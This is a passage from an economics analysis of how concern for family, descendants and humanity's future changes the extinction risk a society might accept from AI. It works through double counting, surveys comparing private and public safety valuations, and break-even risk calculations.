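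The paper's formulas can be used to calculate how concern for descendants changes break-even risks, although the paper doesn't calculate these risks itself. Suppose that without AI, the extinction risk is 0.1% a year and the individual death rate is 1.25% a year, which by itself gives a life expectancy of 80 years. Suppose also that every year of life is equally good and that births keep the population constant. AI would halve the individual death rate but might kill everyone at the start.

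| | Expected years of welfare without AI | With AI, if nobody dies at the start | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish person | 74 | 138 | 46% |
| Genetic lineage (births count at half strength) | 138 | 242 | 43% |
| Dynasty or planner | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0% |

The selfish person would take an enormous risk for a longer life, but the dynasty would take none, because a new member replaces each one who dies and longer lives with fewer births leave its total unchanged. People who thought like the head of a dynasty would therefore have little reason to accept the much higher risks that Jones found when AI also halves the death rate.

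The three would accept the same risk if AI made life better instead of longer. If it made every year 1% better for as long as humanity lasted, each would accept a risk of about 1%. The dynasty has far more to lose than the selfish person, but its gains are larger in the same proportion. Concern for one's descendants therefore lowers the break-even risk only if the gains from AI are longer lives or stop with the present generation. Whether an analyst should count unborn strangers is a separate question.

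The dynasty's answer depends on people being replaceable, which poorly describes how people feel about their families. Few parents would accept that a new baby makes up for a dead child. Someone who loves her living relatives wants them to live longer and also wants the family to continue, so her break-even risk probably lies between the selfish person's and the dynasty's.

The paradox in the paper's title is that a greater danger of extinction makes people less willing to pay to prevent it. If the yearly risk in the example were 1% instead of 0.1%, the dynasty would expect 100 years of welfare instead of 1,000, and avoiding a one-off 1% risk would be worth one year instead of ten. Growiec and Prettner allow an exception if people believe an intervention would reduce the danger itself, which covers much of what anyone would propose, including safety research. The paradox is more convincing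 when humanity faces several dangers and can remove only one. It doesn't change the break-even risk for AI when the gains last as long as humanity does, because a shorter future reduces the gains and the losses alike.

### Whether people mind dying together more than dying alone

The evolutionary argument for a stronger fear of shared risks applies even to people who care only about themselves. Robson and Samuelson (2019), in *Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations*, explain it using a simple model in which everyone has a random number of offspring and then dies.

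Suppose each individual has either one or three offspring, with equal chances. If each individual's luck is separate, the population roughly doubles each generation and grows about 1,024-fold in ten generations. If everyone has the same luck in each generation, a typical run has five good generations and five bad ones, and the population grows only 243-fold. Natural selection should therefore favour animals that avoid shared gambles. If the bad outcome is no offspring at all, a single bad shared draw ends the population.

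Robson and Samuelson then show how much the penalty for shared risk depends on how the gamble is described. Robatto and Szentes found no penalty when a population grows continuously and the gamble is over its growth rate. The two results don't conflict, because they compare the shared gamble with different averages. In the example, a population facing a shared gamble grows more slowly than it would if everyone had the average number of offspring, which is two, but exactly as fast as it would at the average growth rate, which multiplies it by 1.73 in each generation.

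Their own contribution is to give the population an age structure. Rare shared changes in fertility then slow long-run growth if they affect older parents but speed it up if they affect younger ones. Rare shared changes in death rates speed up growth whatever age they affect, compared with a constant death rate at the same average. The evolutionary argument therefore doesn't show that people should generally dislike dying in the same disaster as others. In Robson and Samuelson (2009), *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, shared uncertainty about survival also makes people more impatient, so they give less weight to both distant gains and distant losses.

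The argument looks strongest for extinction, since no later growth can make up for it. But nobody's ancestors lived through an extinction of their own species, so past selection can't have acted on it directly. Even if evolution did give people a greater fear of shared death, an analyst would still have to measure that fear by asking people to compare a private risk with a shared risk of the same size. If they minded the shared risk more for their own sake, the difference would belong among their private values, and the break-even risk would fall.

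### Which family components to count

For a catastrophe that kills everyone, the analyst can sort the family's concerns as follows.

| Component | Treatment | Effect on the break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure in one's own family life | Keep, as part of the value of one's own life | None if measured values already include it |
| A spouse's stated value for the other's safety | Don't add it to a household payment that already includes it | Adding it would wrongly lower the risk |
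| Survivors' grief and lost support | Drop | Raises it |
| Comfort from providing for survivors | Remove it from the measured value only if the dependants aren't in the sum | Lowers it |
| Children's own lives | Count once, using parents' payments less any grief in them | Lowers it if children's values are higher than adults' |
| Continuation of the family | Add to both gains and losses, if at all | None for lasting improvements, lower for longer lives |
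| Extra dislike of dying with everyone else | Add only if people report it for their own sake | Lowers it |

The two largest corrections have opposite effects. Removing the 30% of each value of life that reflects survivors' grief and lost support raises the example's break-even risk from 1.28% to 1.83%. Counting a fifth of the population as children, at 2.1 times the adult value, then lowers it to 1.50%. The evidence for the second correction is better, because several surveys have compared adults and children directly, while the 30% is an assumption. An analyst without better evidence on the survivors' share could reasonably leave that share in and note that the resulting break-even risk is somewhat too low.

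## Entering concern for humanity's future once

Many people without children still want there to be people alive in 300 years. Concern for a husband or a neighbour is fairly easy to account for, because the sum already includes their own gains and losses. Concern for people in 300 years is harder to account for, because the analyst may or may not have included them in the sum.

In a hypothetical country of identical people, each person gains $150,000 from AI and values their own life at $10 million. If only these private values count, the break-even risk is $150,000 / $10 million, or 1.5%. Each person would also pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance that humanity dies out the day after their own natural death. Since this payment doesn't extend their life, it reflects only their concern for humanity's future, and it implies that they value that future at $10 million. Adding this value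 raises each person's loss from extinction by AI to $20 million and lowers the break-even risk to 0.75%. If the analyst enters the $10 million a second time, the loss becomes $30 million and the break-even risk falls to 0.5%.

An analyst can count concern for future generations twice without noticing, by adding a term for future generations to survey answers that already include that concern, or by counting future people in their own right and then adding living people's concern for them. The correct treatment depends on which people the sum includes and on what living people care about.

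| Who is in the sum | What living people care about | What to do with their concern |
|---|---|---|
| Only living people | Future people's welfare | Enter it once |
| Living and future people | Future people's welfare | Leave it out |
| Either | The continuation of humanity, whoever benefits | Enter it once, as a separate item |

We assume for now that AI brings future people no gains, so their only stake in the decision is the risk that they will never live.

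### When only living people are in the sum

The economist and politician Andrew Leigh points out in a University of Tasmania lecture, *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), that people not yet born cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue for damages. Their interests affect policy only through the values of people now alive. An analyst who sums over only living people and leaves out their concern for the future therefore gives future people no weight. That concern should be counted once, and 0.75% is the right figure.

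Leigh also calls the loss to future people an externality, a harm to people with no part in the decision, if one gives their welfare any moral weight. He contrasts the view that only effects on living people matter with the view that more good lives make the world better, and finds it hard to believe that additional lives worth living have no moral value. An analyst could accept both of his points and arrive at 0.5% by adding the externality to a figure that already includes what living people would pay to protect the future.

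Shulman and Thornley define pure longtermist goods as goods that do little for people now alive but improve humanity's long-term prospects. Their main example is a refuge, a large shelter whose occupants could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilisation. A refuge would save few of the people alive today, so counting only their private interests would justify spending almost nothing on it. Shulman and Thornley propose that governments also count what citizens would pay to uphold their moral commitments, and fund such goods up to that amount. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year, which the two think would be enough to build extensive refuges.

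Shulman and Thornley reject the alternative of treating the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad whatever citizens think. That premise would justify very large sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. A government might cut Social Security and medical care to build sealed underground colonies or pay researchers high salaries to stay away from risky technologies. Voters would soon remove a government that did this. Shulman and Thornley therefore want people who care strongly about the distant future to persuade their fellow citizens rather than press governments to spend more than citizens are willing to pay. This argument is about what a democratic government may do, and it doesn't show that future people matter less than living ones.

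The $5 is an illustration of how far a small sum would go, not an estimate, and the break-even risk depends heavily on the size of the concern. Suppose $5 a year for ten years bought refuges that cut the chance of extinction by 1 in 1,000. Each person would then value humanity's future at $50 / 0.001, or $50,000, which is 1/200 of the $10 million in the example. Entering $50,000 lowers the break-even risk only from 1.5% to 1.49%.

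What people now give to charity isn't a good guide either. Shulman and Thornley note that some people may contribute only if others do. Caplin and Leahy (2000), in *The Social Discount Rate*, recall a similar argument by the economists Amartya Sen and Stephen Marglin, who showed that altruistic people may vote for a more far-sighted policy than any of them would choose alone, because the policy makes everyone else provide for the future too. The sum should include what people would pay if everyone else also had to contribute.

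### Jones's term for future generations

Jones allows for future generations by adding a term, W_F, to the value of life. The baseline, in which the best level of safety spending is 15.8% of GDP a year, sets it to zero. In one variant,

W_F = N_F × V_F,

where V_F is the value of a future person's life and N_F is the effective number of future people, as a multiple of the present population. Jones sets V_F at twice the value of an average living American's remaining life, because that American is about 40 and a newborn has a whole life ahead. N_F is one. The value of avoiding extinction triples, and the best level of spending rises to 29.5%. Jones also ran ten million simulations with randomly drawn values for the uncertain quantities. The same change in those raised average spending from 8.1% to 18.4% of GDP and reduced the share of simulations in which it was best to spend nothing from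 33% to 15%.

The formula works whether W_F stands for the representative agent's feelings about future people or for the weight a planner gives them. Jones calls the variant a "quite limited degree of altruism", which suggests the first reading. An analyst can legitimately use either, but adding a separate W_F for each counts the same people twice.

In the example, Jones's variant would give a W_F of $20 million and a break-even risk of 0.5%. Entering a concern of $10 million twice also gives 0.5%. Someone who sees only the 0.5% can't tell which the analyst did, so it is better to report the value of people's own lives and the value of the future separately.

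### When future people are already in the sum

If each living person also has one future counterpart, whose life is worth $10 million and who gains nothing from AI, the total gain per living person is $150,000, the total loss is $20 million, and the break-even risk is 0.75%. If living people care about their counterparts' welfare, adding that concern lowers the break-even risk to 0.5%. This implicitly gives a future life twice the weight of a living one, which nobody has argued for.

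The sum can include future people without an explicit term for them. Shulman and Thornley value a reduction of 0.1 percentage points in the risk of global catastrophe at $646 billion or more, using the number of Americans the catastrophe would kill. They calculate that Americans alive in 2025 would receive about 80% of the years of life saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035, which accounts for $517 billion of the value. The rest would go to people not yet in the country in 2025, most of whom presumably hadn't been born. An analyst who kept the $646 billion and added would-be parents' concern for children they expect to have by 2035 would count those children twice.

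Discounting can have the opposite effect. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a life worth $10 million a century from now counts for only about $76,000 today. Leigh notes that at this rate Christopher Columbus would be worth more than all eight billion people now alive. An analyst who includes future people but discounts their lives at 5% gives them almost no weight. Living people's concern for them may then be the larger entry, and it is worth checking whether living people themselves mean to discount future lives so steeply.

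### When people value the continuation itself

Some people may want humanity to go on for reasons that have little to do with how well anyone's life goes. They may want the arts and sciences to continue, or just dislike the idea of a universe with nobody in it. Comparing two futures with the same ten billion happy lives can separate this wish from concern for welfare. In one, everybody lives during the next century and then humanity ends. In the other, the lives are spread over a thousand years. Someone who cares only about welfare has no reason to prefer either, so a person who would give something up for the longer future values continuation.

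A close parallel in economics is existence value, the amount people would pay for something to go on existing even if they never use or see it. Kenneth McConnell asked in a 1997 article whether altruism undermines existence value. The question arises because a person may want a forest to survive partly for the sake of others who will visit it, and the sum may already include those visitors' own values. If someone values the forest whether or not anybody visits it, that value can't repeat the visitors' values.

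Shulman and Thornley mention two American precedents for counting people's moral commitments. In a rule on access to public buildings, the Department of Justice noted that the benefits would justify the costs even if people who don't use wheelchairs would pay only pennies on average for wheelchair access. But the total already includes wheelchair users' own benefits, so adding other people's concern for them may count those benefits twice. In 1989 an appeals court rejected the Interior Department's method of measuring environmental damage because it left out the existence value of wilderness. The court's decision is the better precedent for humanity's future because a wilderness has no gains and losses of its own for an analyst to add up.

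Suppose that future people are in the sum and gain $150,000 each from AI, as living people do. The total gain per living person is $300,000, the total loss is $20 million, and the break-even risk is 1.5%. If each living person also values the continuation of humanity at $10 million, the loss rises to $30 million and the break-even risk falls to 1%. Nothing has been counted twice, and there is no missing entry on the gain side, because better lives for future people don't satisfy a wish for humanity to continue. But if the $10 million is concern for future people's lives, and the analyst has ignored living people's pleasure in those people's gains, the arithmetic also gives 1%, and there it is a mistake. (An analyst who follows Dworkin or Harsanyi would leave out the wish for continuation in any case.)

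Surveys suggest that many people's concern for humanity's future is partly about welfare. Shulman and Thornley cite a study by Schubert, Caviola and Faber in which 23% of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The figure rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked them to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. People who value only humanity's continuation would have no reason to change their answer based on how good the future would be.

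Whichever form the concern takes, it applies only to catastrophes that humanity doesn't recover from. Shulman and Thornley use Toby Ord's estimates for the next 100 years, which give about a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war but only a 0.1% chance that nuclear war permanently destroys humanity's potential. An analyst who counted the whole value of the future as lost in every nuclear war would overstate the expected loss of the future by a factor of fifty. Likewise, if only one in ten of the AI catastrophes that would kill everybody in the example country also ended humanity, the expected loss of the future would be $1 million a person, and the break-even risk would be 1.36% instead of 0.75%.

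### One future and 340 million people

If the example country has 340 million people, as the United States does, and each values humanity's future at $10 million, the total is $3.4 quadrillion. This may look like counting humanity's one future 340 million times.

Samuelson's condition adds up what each person would give up for a public good. One lighthouse worth $10 to each of 1,000 shipowners is worth $10,000 in total, because each owner benefits from it without leaving less for the others. Leigh describes the survival of the species as a global public good, so the same addition applies. The total measures what 340 million people would give up, and each would give up something of their own.

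The gains also add up over the same people. The country gains $51 trillion from AI and would lose $6.8 quadrillion in an extinction, which gives the same break-even risk as for one person, 0.75%. If the analyst counted concern for humanity's future only once, at $10 million for the whole country, the break-even risk would go back to 1.5%. That would value 340 million people's concern for humanity at no more than one of their lives.

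The objection has some force if the analyst treats the $3.4 quadrillion as a measure of how much future people themselves would lose. Suppose the next generation also has 340 million members, each with a life worth $10 million. A living person whose concern for them comes to $10 million gives each of them a weight of about 3 in a billion. Summed over everyone alive, these weights give each future person a total weight of one. Counting this concern therefore has the same effect as including future people in the sum directly, and doing both gives them a weight of two.

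As with concern for living strangers, a small change in the weight a person puts on each future person greatly changes the total. A weight of one in a million would imply that an ordinary person would pay $340,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of extinction after her death, which hardly anyone could afford. Analysts should therefore measure what a person would pay for humanity's whole future, instead of asking about one future person and multiplying.

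### When future people would gain too

Concern for other living people cancels out because people care about others' gains as well as their losses. Shulman and Thornley accept this argument, which they take from EPA, but say that it doesn't apply to refuges. Living people pay for the refuges, so future people bear no cost to set against their benefit. The same holds for Jones's question of how much to spend on making AI safer, since the money comes out of consumption today. Adding W_F to the benefits of safety therefore doesn't leave out a matching cost to future people.

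The decision whether to build AI is different, because future people may gain from it. Let G be a living person's own gain and V the value of her own life. Let H be what future people's gains are worth to her, and F what the loss of the future would cost her. Her break-even risk is approximately

p = (G + H) / (V + F).

Concern for the future leaves this at G / V only if H / F equals G / V. In the example, where F is $10 million, H would have to be $150,000. This could happen if the alternative to building AI now were never to build it, and if AI improved every future life as much as it improved the lives of people living now.

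The alternative to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) now is more likely to be building it later than never building it. *Possible Divergence in AGI Risk Tolerance between Selfish and Altruistic agents*, a short forum post, compares activating AGI today, at a 50% risk of extinction, with waiting 70 years until the risk is 1%. A 55-year-old might accept the 50% risk for the chance of a far longer life. Future generations would hardly benefit from getting AGI earlier, because they would have it anyway, and they would never exist if humanity died out.

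The post has no model, but a rough calculation supports it. Suppose humanity otherwise faces a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, so it can expect about 1,000 more years, and AI would make each of those years better by the same amount. If AI arrives 70 years later, humanity misses the improvement for about 68 of the 1,000 expected years, or 6.8%. Building AI now is then worth about $10,000 to a living person for the future's sake, instead of $150,000. Most people now alive wouldn't see AI if it came in 70 years, so their own gain from building it now is still close to $150,000.

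| Future people's gain from building AI now | Value of that gain to each living person | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 0.75% |
| The same as living people's, if AI would otherwise never arrive | $150,000 | 1.5% |
| The same as living people's, if AI would otherwise arrive in 70 years | $10,000 | 0.80% |

Cancellation has almost disappeared in the last row, but it returns if people's concern doesn't reach far into the future. A reader who replied to the post argued that people predict so badly beyond about 20 years that considering one future generation is enough. If AI came 70 years later, members of the next generation would spend most of their lives waiting for it. They would therefore gain nearly as much from speed as living people, and the break-even risk would be close to 1.5%. An analyst therefore needs to know whether people are thinking of their grandchildren's time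 or of the next thousand years.

Concern for the distant future can make people accept more risk if AI would protect humanity from other dangers. If AI's only benefit to future people were to halve the yearly risk of extinction from other causes, humanity's expected future would double to 2,000 years. Having that protection 70 years earlier would be worth about $680,000 to each living person, while a catastrophe would destroy a future worth $20 million to that person. The break-even risk would then be about 2.7%, nearly twice the private figure. This result depends entirely on the assumption that AI, if it arrived safely, would make the world safer.

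### The same dispute over discounting

Economists who study saving and climate change have argued about the same double counting for decades. According to Eden, one camp, which she associates with William Nordhaus, holds that society should care about future generations because people today care about them. Another, which she associates with Nicholas Stern, holds that future people deserve consideration regardless of how much their ancestors love them. A planner who accepts both reasons counts children twice, once for their own sake and once through their parents' love for them.

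Farhi and Werning (2007), in *Inequality and social discounting*, give a strong reason to use the separate weight, rather than rely on living people's concern alone, when a decision affects many generations. They model families in which parents care about their descendants and have needs that the planner can't observe. If the planner counts only the first generation's welfare, the efficient policy makes inequality grow without limit and drives everybody's consumption towards zero, even though parents in every generation love their children. They then study policies that also value later generations directly, with a weight that shrinks over time.

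Eden's result that concern for descendants cancels out also applies to this planner. If parents give their children's welfare a weight of one half and the planner counts both generations equally, the children's welfare gets a total weight of 1.5. But the parents' welfare also gets a weight of 1.5 once the planner includes the grandparents' concern for them.

In the AI example, counting future people's losses twice gave a break-even risk of 0.5%. Suppose that earlier generations cared about the people now alive as much as those people care about the future. Every living person's gain and loss then also counts twice. The total gain is $300,000 and the total loss is $40 million, which brings the break-even risk back to 0.75%.

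Whether the wishes of the dead should count depends on whether the planner is adding up preferences or experiences. If the planner adds up preferences, Eden sees no way to leave out those of the dead without violating the Pareto principle. If the planner adds up experiences, nothing that happens now can affect what the dead experience, although a habit of respecting their wishes may reassure living people that later generations will respect theirs.

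Eden also uses past and projected population growth to estimate how much the choice matters. If the planner counts all generations equally, ignoring family love changes the yearly discount rate by at most 0.01 percentage points over the next thousand years. If the planner leaves out past generations, the error is about 0.25 points over the next 25 years. With past generations included, the error is tiny because families love each generation about equally. Eden stresses that the reason is not that people care little about their families. When past generations are left out, nothing offsets living parents' love for their children. Drawing on the cost of raising children, Eden estimates that parents give a child's lifetime consumption about 6.7% of the weight they give their own. If living people's concern for future people were equally strong, counting it on top of future people's own losses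 would lower the break-even risk only from 0.75% to 0.73%.

These results may not carry over to extinction, which drastically changes the population path. Eden warns that family love may still matter when comparing different population paths, for example because people care about having children at all, as well as about how much their children consume.

Bernheim (1989) finds in *Intergenerational Altruism, Dynastic Equilibria and Social Welfare* that a planner's aims are also ordinarily inconsistent over time if the planner counts living people's concern for their descendants but stops counting it when they die. Suppose people give their children a weight of one half and their grandchildren a quarter, and the planner counts each generation equally. While the oldest generation is alive, its grandchildren count 1.17 times as much as its children. After it dies, they count 1.5 times as much.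 If the planner had promised each generation a share, it would now want to break that promise, although nobody's feelings had changed. One remedy Bernheim considers is for the planner to commit to respecting the preferences of generations that have died.

Caplin and Leahy find the same structure in one person's life. They treat a person at 30 and at 60 as separate selves with different preferences, because people discount the past as well as the future. Economists normally judge a policy by the preferences of the present self, which Caplin and Leahy call the "dictatorship of the present". Giving the later selves even a little weight makes the planner more patient than the person is today. If people discount the future at about 5% a year and give no weight to the past, a planner who gives each future year's self a twentieth of the present self's weight values pleasures in all years equally.

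Caplin and Leahy's planner counts the same pleasure several times, and they consider when that is justified. The nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons thought that people care about the future because anticipating it makes them happy or unhappy now. On this view, people enjoy a holiday when they look forward to it, when they have it and when they remember it, so the planner should count it each time. Samuelson thought that only present consumption gives pleasure, so a person's concern for her future is a judgement about what to choose on behalf of her later selves, not an extra pleasure.

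Eden reports a similar disagreement about children. Dworkin, Milgrom and the economist Itai Sher object to counting altruism as an extra benefit, especially when it expresses a moral view. Debraj Ray replies that parents get real pleasure from their children's happiness and pain from their suffering. Ray is probably right about most parents in ordinary life. But if an AI catastrophe killed everyone suddenly, nobody would be left to feel pain at the loss of the future, so the $10 million in the example must reflect a judgement about what matters. If the sum already includes future people, adding the $10 million counts them twice.

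Living people might still worry about extinction beforehand, and that worry harms them whether or not a catastrophe happens. The analyst should therefore subtract the harm from the gains instead of multiplying it by the risk. If each person's worry is equivalent to a $10,000 loss, the gain falls to $140,000, and the break-even risk when future people are included falls from 0.75% to 0.70%.

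## Asking people about their own risk and other people's

An analyst can't know whether to add concern for others to a measured value without knowing how much of that concern the value already includes. Wages mostly reflect what people want for themselves, so the evidence on concern for others comes largely from surveys, where a small change in wording can change what people include in their answers.

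Bergstrom gives the example of a survey that asks for the most a household would pay for a programme that increases the number of whooping cranes by 10%. Some people may assume that the increase depends entirely on their own contribution, which Bergstrom calls Question A. Others may think the researchers want the largest tax rise they would accept for themselves and people like them (Question B). He expects people with strong concern for others to give a much larger answer to Question A, and he argues that benefit-cost analysis needs the answer to Question B. A survey on what people would pay to remove a 1% chance of extinction from AI would have the same ambiguity.

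### Four ways to word the question

Suppose four people face the same small risk of death, and each would pay $100 to remove the risk to their own life. A researcher could ask one of them what they would pay for a device that protects only its owner. She could instead ask Question A, where the respondent alone pays to protect all four, or Question B, where all four pay the same tax. Or she could use the wording EPA favours, proposed by the economist Per-Olov Johansson in 1994, in which everyone else pays exactly what the programme is worth to them. The answers depend on how much the respondent cares about the other three people's safety and about their money.

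| Respondent | Weight on others' safety | Weight on others' money | Device for the respondent only | Question A: respondent pays alone | Question B: same tax on all four | Johansson's wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0 | 0 | $100 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Purely altruistic | 0.5 | 0.5 | $100 | $250 | $100 | $100 |
| Cares only about others' safety | 0.5 | 0 | $100 | $250 | $250 | $250 |
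| Cares more about safety than money | 0.5 | 0.25 | $100 | $250 | $143 | $175 |

Three people with quite different attitudes all answer $250 to Question A, because it doesn't prompt them to think about what the others would pay. An analyst who adds up their answers counts the benefits but not those payments. Question B gives the private value times the safety multiplier in every case.

Johansson's wording works in the first three cases, but it overstates the multiplier for someone who cares about other people's safety and money, but more about their safety. Such a person offers $175, assuming the others pay only $100 each. If all four paid $175, each would regret the others' extra payments and would rather have no programme.

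This error is small in a group of four but very large in a country. If 300 million people each gave every stranger's safety a weight of one in a million and every stranger's money half that weight, each would accept a uniform tax of about $200 for a risk reduction worth $100 to them privately. Johansson's wording would lead them to answer $15,100. The wording correctly shows whether the multiplier is above or below one, but not how large it is for a risk that threatens a whole population.

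Question B has a weakness too, because the respondent has to guess how much other people want the programme. Suppose a pure altruist believes the other three would each pay only $50 for their own safety. She would then accept a tax of at most $70, although she would pay $100 for a device of her own.

Bergstrom suggests avoiding these problems by asking people to ignore any benefits or costs to others when they say what a change is worth to them. This is enough if the analyst wants only private values. To learn whether people care more about others' safety than about others' money, a researcher has to word the question in more than one way and compare the answers.

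### Private devices and public programmes

Viscusi, Magat and Forrest (1987), in *Altruistic and private valuations of risk reduction*, surveyed 785 consumers about two pairs of injuries from insecticide. Respondents would pay an average of $2,080 or $3,680, depending on the pair, for each pair prevented in their own household. They would pay $5.01 or $9.06 for every 1,000 pairs prevented in the rest of their state, and $1.72 or $2.39 for every 1,000 prevented elsewhere in the United States.

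A household therefore gave a stranger's injury in the same state about 2.4 millionths of the weight it gave its own, and an injury in another state somewhat less than one millionth. That is close to the one-in-a-million weight used in the examples about large populations.

Small weights on other households can add up to a large total across a state. Bergstrom reports that people in Greensboro, North Carolina, would pay about five times as much to reduce a hazard for all North Carolinians as for themselves alone, and about six times as much to reduce it for all Americans. His phrasing suggests that the five includes the respondent's own share, but Viscusi and colleagues priced the household and the rest of the state separately. North Carolina had roughly 2.3 million households at the time, so at a weight of 2.4 millionths each, a household's concern for them comes to about 5.5 times its concern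 for itself. The five is therefore probably for other people alone, which would make the payment for the whole state about six times the private value.

The same arithmetic for the rest of the country gives 56 to 71 times the private value, far more than six. The two national figures are consistent only if the national campaign would have cut each person's risk by much less.

As Bergstrom describes the survey, people said what they would pay for an advertising campaign that protected others. That is closer to Question A than to Question B, so neither figure is a safety multiplier. If people gave strangers' money half the weight they gave strangers' safety, a ratio of 5.5 would imply a multiplier of only 1.7.

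Studies of road safety have found the opposite pattern. Johannesson, Johansson and O'Connor (1996), in *The value of private safety versus the value of public safety*, offered one group of Swedes a safety device for their cars and another group a road improvement programme that would reduce risk by the same amount. People were willing to pay more for the device. The economists called this surprising, but showed that some kinds of altruist could rationally answer that way.

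Andersson and Lindberg sent their Örebro questionnaires to 1,950 people in 1998 and got 1,040 back. They asked one group about renting the safety device for themselves and another about paying an annual fee for a programme that removed the traffic risk for everybody. They told the second group that the programme wouldn't slow anyone down or restrict how they travelled, and stressed that everyone in the municipality would have to pay. People were willing to pay an average of about $400 a year for the private device and $130 for the public programme. A different statistical method gave about $590 and $340. The public programme was therefore worth 33% to 57% as much as the private device, although it protected 120,000 people instead of one.

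A Danish experiment came out in between. In *The value of mortality risk reductions*, Gyrd-Hansen, Kjær and Nielsen (2016) found that people offered about 0.8 times as much for public road improvements as for private safety equipment, but the difference could have been due to chance. They also note that two studies of health programmes found higher payments for the public version.

### Gifts, vouchers and the safety multiplier

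These comparisons measure how much concern for others adds to people's payments, but not directly what kind of concern it is. Andersson and Lindberg tried to find out by asking two of their groups about renting a device for a relative or friend. People valued the other person's device at a third to a half as much as their own, close to the weight of one half in the example of A, B and C. Of those asked, 19% to 24% would rent the device at the stated price. Andersson and Lindberg then asked those who would whether they would instead give a voucher for the same amount, which the recipient could spend on the device or anything else.

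A pure altruist should like the voucher at least as much as the device, since the recipient can still choose the device. But only 14% to 18% of the people who had agreed to rent a device for somebody else would also buy the voucher. Andersson and Lindberg concluded that people most likely cared only about the other person's safety. However, there were only 84 people in this group, and about 13 of them accepted the voucher. People may also find it awkward to give a friend the equivalent of cash, whatever they think about the friend's safety.

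The 2007 study of nicotine patches by Jacobsson, Johannesson and Borgquist supports the same conclusion. According to Andersson and Lindberg, 41% of the participants were willing to donate patches to a diabetic smoker. Of these donors, 81% said they would have given less in money and 19% said they would have given the same. The multiplier depends on the ratio between concern for a stranger's health and concern for the stranger's income, which these answers don't measure.

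Long tried to measure that ratio by surveying 500 people about relatives, friends, co-workers, acquaintances, and American and foreign strangers of different ages. The survey went beyond trade-offs between money and safety, so he could compare the value people put on their own survival with the value they put on other people's. He estimated a multiplier of 1.57 for a policy that protects everyone equally. In the version he published later, *Altruism and the Statistical Value of Human Life for Policy and Regulation* (2021), he concludes that the usual values of life are too low by a factor of two to three. The multiplier is largest for policies that affect children.

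The choice among these studies strongly affects the group's break-even risk for A, B and C, which is 1.28% with private values.

| Study | Implied multiplier | Group's break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| Andersson and Lindberg, public against private road safety | 0.33 to 0.57 | 2.2% to 3.9% |
| Gyrd-Hansen and colleagues, public against private road safety | about 0.8 | 1.6% |
| Long, 2013 version | 1.57 | 0.82% |
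| *Altruism and the Statistical Value of Human Life for Policy and Regulation* | 2 to 3 | 0.43% to 0.64% |

The highest figure is nine times the lowest, so an analyst who picks one study and reports a single adjusted figure would make the estimate look more precise than it is.

### Why the answers disagree

The comparisons between public and private safety probably give a multiplier that is too low, because people may prefer a private safety device to a public road programme for reasons unrelated to how much they value other people's lives. Andersson and Lindberg mention that people may doubt that a government will spend the money well. They also suggest that people enjoy giving to someone in particular more than paying a tax, and that some won't contribute if they expect others to avoid paying.

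Gyrd-Hansen and colleagues tested another explanation, that people hold back because they don't want to force others to pay. In 2013 they surveyed 1,200 Danes, split equally among six versions of the questionnaire. Each person made ten choices, each among two safety programmes and no programme. The programmes cut the yearly risk of dying in traffic by 1 to 3 in 100,000 and cost 100 to 5,000 kroner a year for ten years.

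In the standard version, where everybody paid through taxes, households would pay 969 kroner a year for each 1 in 100,000 cut in risk. When a second version added Johansson's condition that everyone else would pay exactly what the initiative was worth to them, the amount rose by 35% to 1,307 kroner. In a third version, people predicted what most of 1,000 randomly chosen Danes would pick. Their predictions implied a value of 466 kroner, about half of the 969 kroner people would pay when answering for themselves.

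The researchers conclude that people offer less out of consideration for others, who they wrongly believe care less about safety. Surveys that use a tax may therefore underestimate how much a society values safety. A laboratory experiment by Messer and colleagues supports this view, because the participants with the most to gain from a public policy offered less for it than for an equal reduction in their private risk.

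The 35% increase could also have come from people who care more about safety than money. In the example of four people, the respondent with that preference offers $143 under a uniform tax and $175 under Johansson's wording, even though she is right about what everyone else wants. If the Danes were like her, the lower figure would be correct. The low predictions for other people favour the researchers' explanation, but both could have contributed. The added sentence may also have reassured people that everyone would pay their share. According to Bergstrom, when another team interviewed people again about why they would pay to restore wildlife, about 40% said they wanted to do their "fair share".

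Another change in wording had a larger effect. Two of the Danish versions described the same kind of road programme, but only one gave the number of deaths it would prevent. People who saw that number offered 969 kroner, 55% more than the 627 offered by people who saw only the risk. The groups weren't quite alike, because only people with access to a car received the version without deaths. Still, the difference suggests that people find it easier to care about 180 lives than about a risk of 3 in 100,000. Any question about human extinction brings other people's deaths to mind, so researchers will find it hard to get answers that reflect only people's concern for themselves.

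People may also answer in different roles. The economist Karine Nyborg distinguishes respondents who answer as consumers, reporting what is good for themselves, from those who answer as citizens, reporting what they think society should do. A citizen who cares about everyone equally will answer Question B with the tax she thinks is best for the average person, which may be more or less than the programme is worth to her.

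Her answer is a guess about other people's values, so adding up millions of such answers means adding up millions of guesses about the same average. The total is right if the guesses are right, but the Danish predictions were only half of what people actually offered. If some respondents answer as consumers and others as citizens, the total combines private values with opinions on policy. A survey can at least ask respondents afterwards whether they answered as consumers or as citizens.

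### What the public has told researchers about AI risk

*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports on a 2025 survey of 933 Australians that comes closest to measuring a break-even risk. Half wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years. In another question, 80% supported delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Most supported even a 50-year delay.

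The support for a delay doesn't show that people care about others, because a selfish person could support one too. If she values her life at $10 million, reducing her risk of death by 4.5 percentage points is worth $450,000 to her. In the example of a country where AI brings each person $150,000, she would support the delay even if it meant never getting AI.

The refusal to accept a 1% risk is harder to explain by self-interest. Suppose a self-interested person expects to live another 40 years and AI would add 20 more. If every year is equally good, she should accept a risk of up to 1 − 40/60, or 33%, before counting any benefit from solving climate change. If she discounts the future at 3% a year, she should still accept up to 16%.

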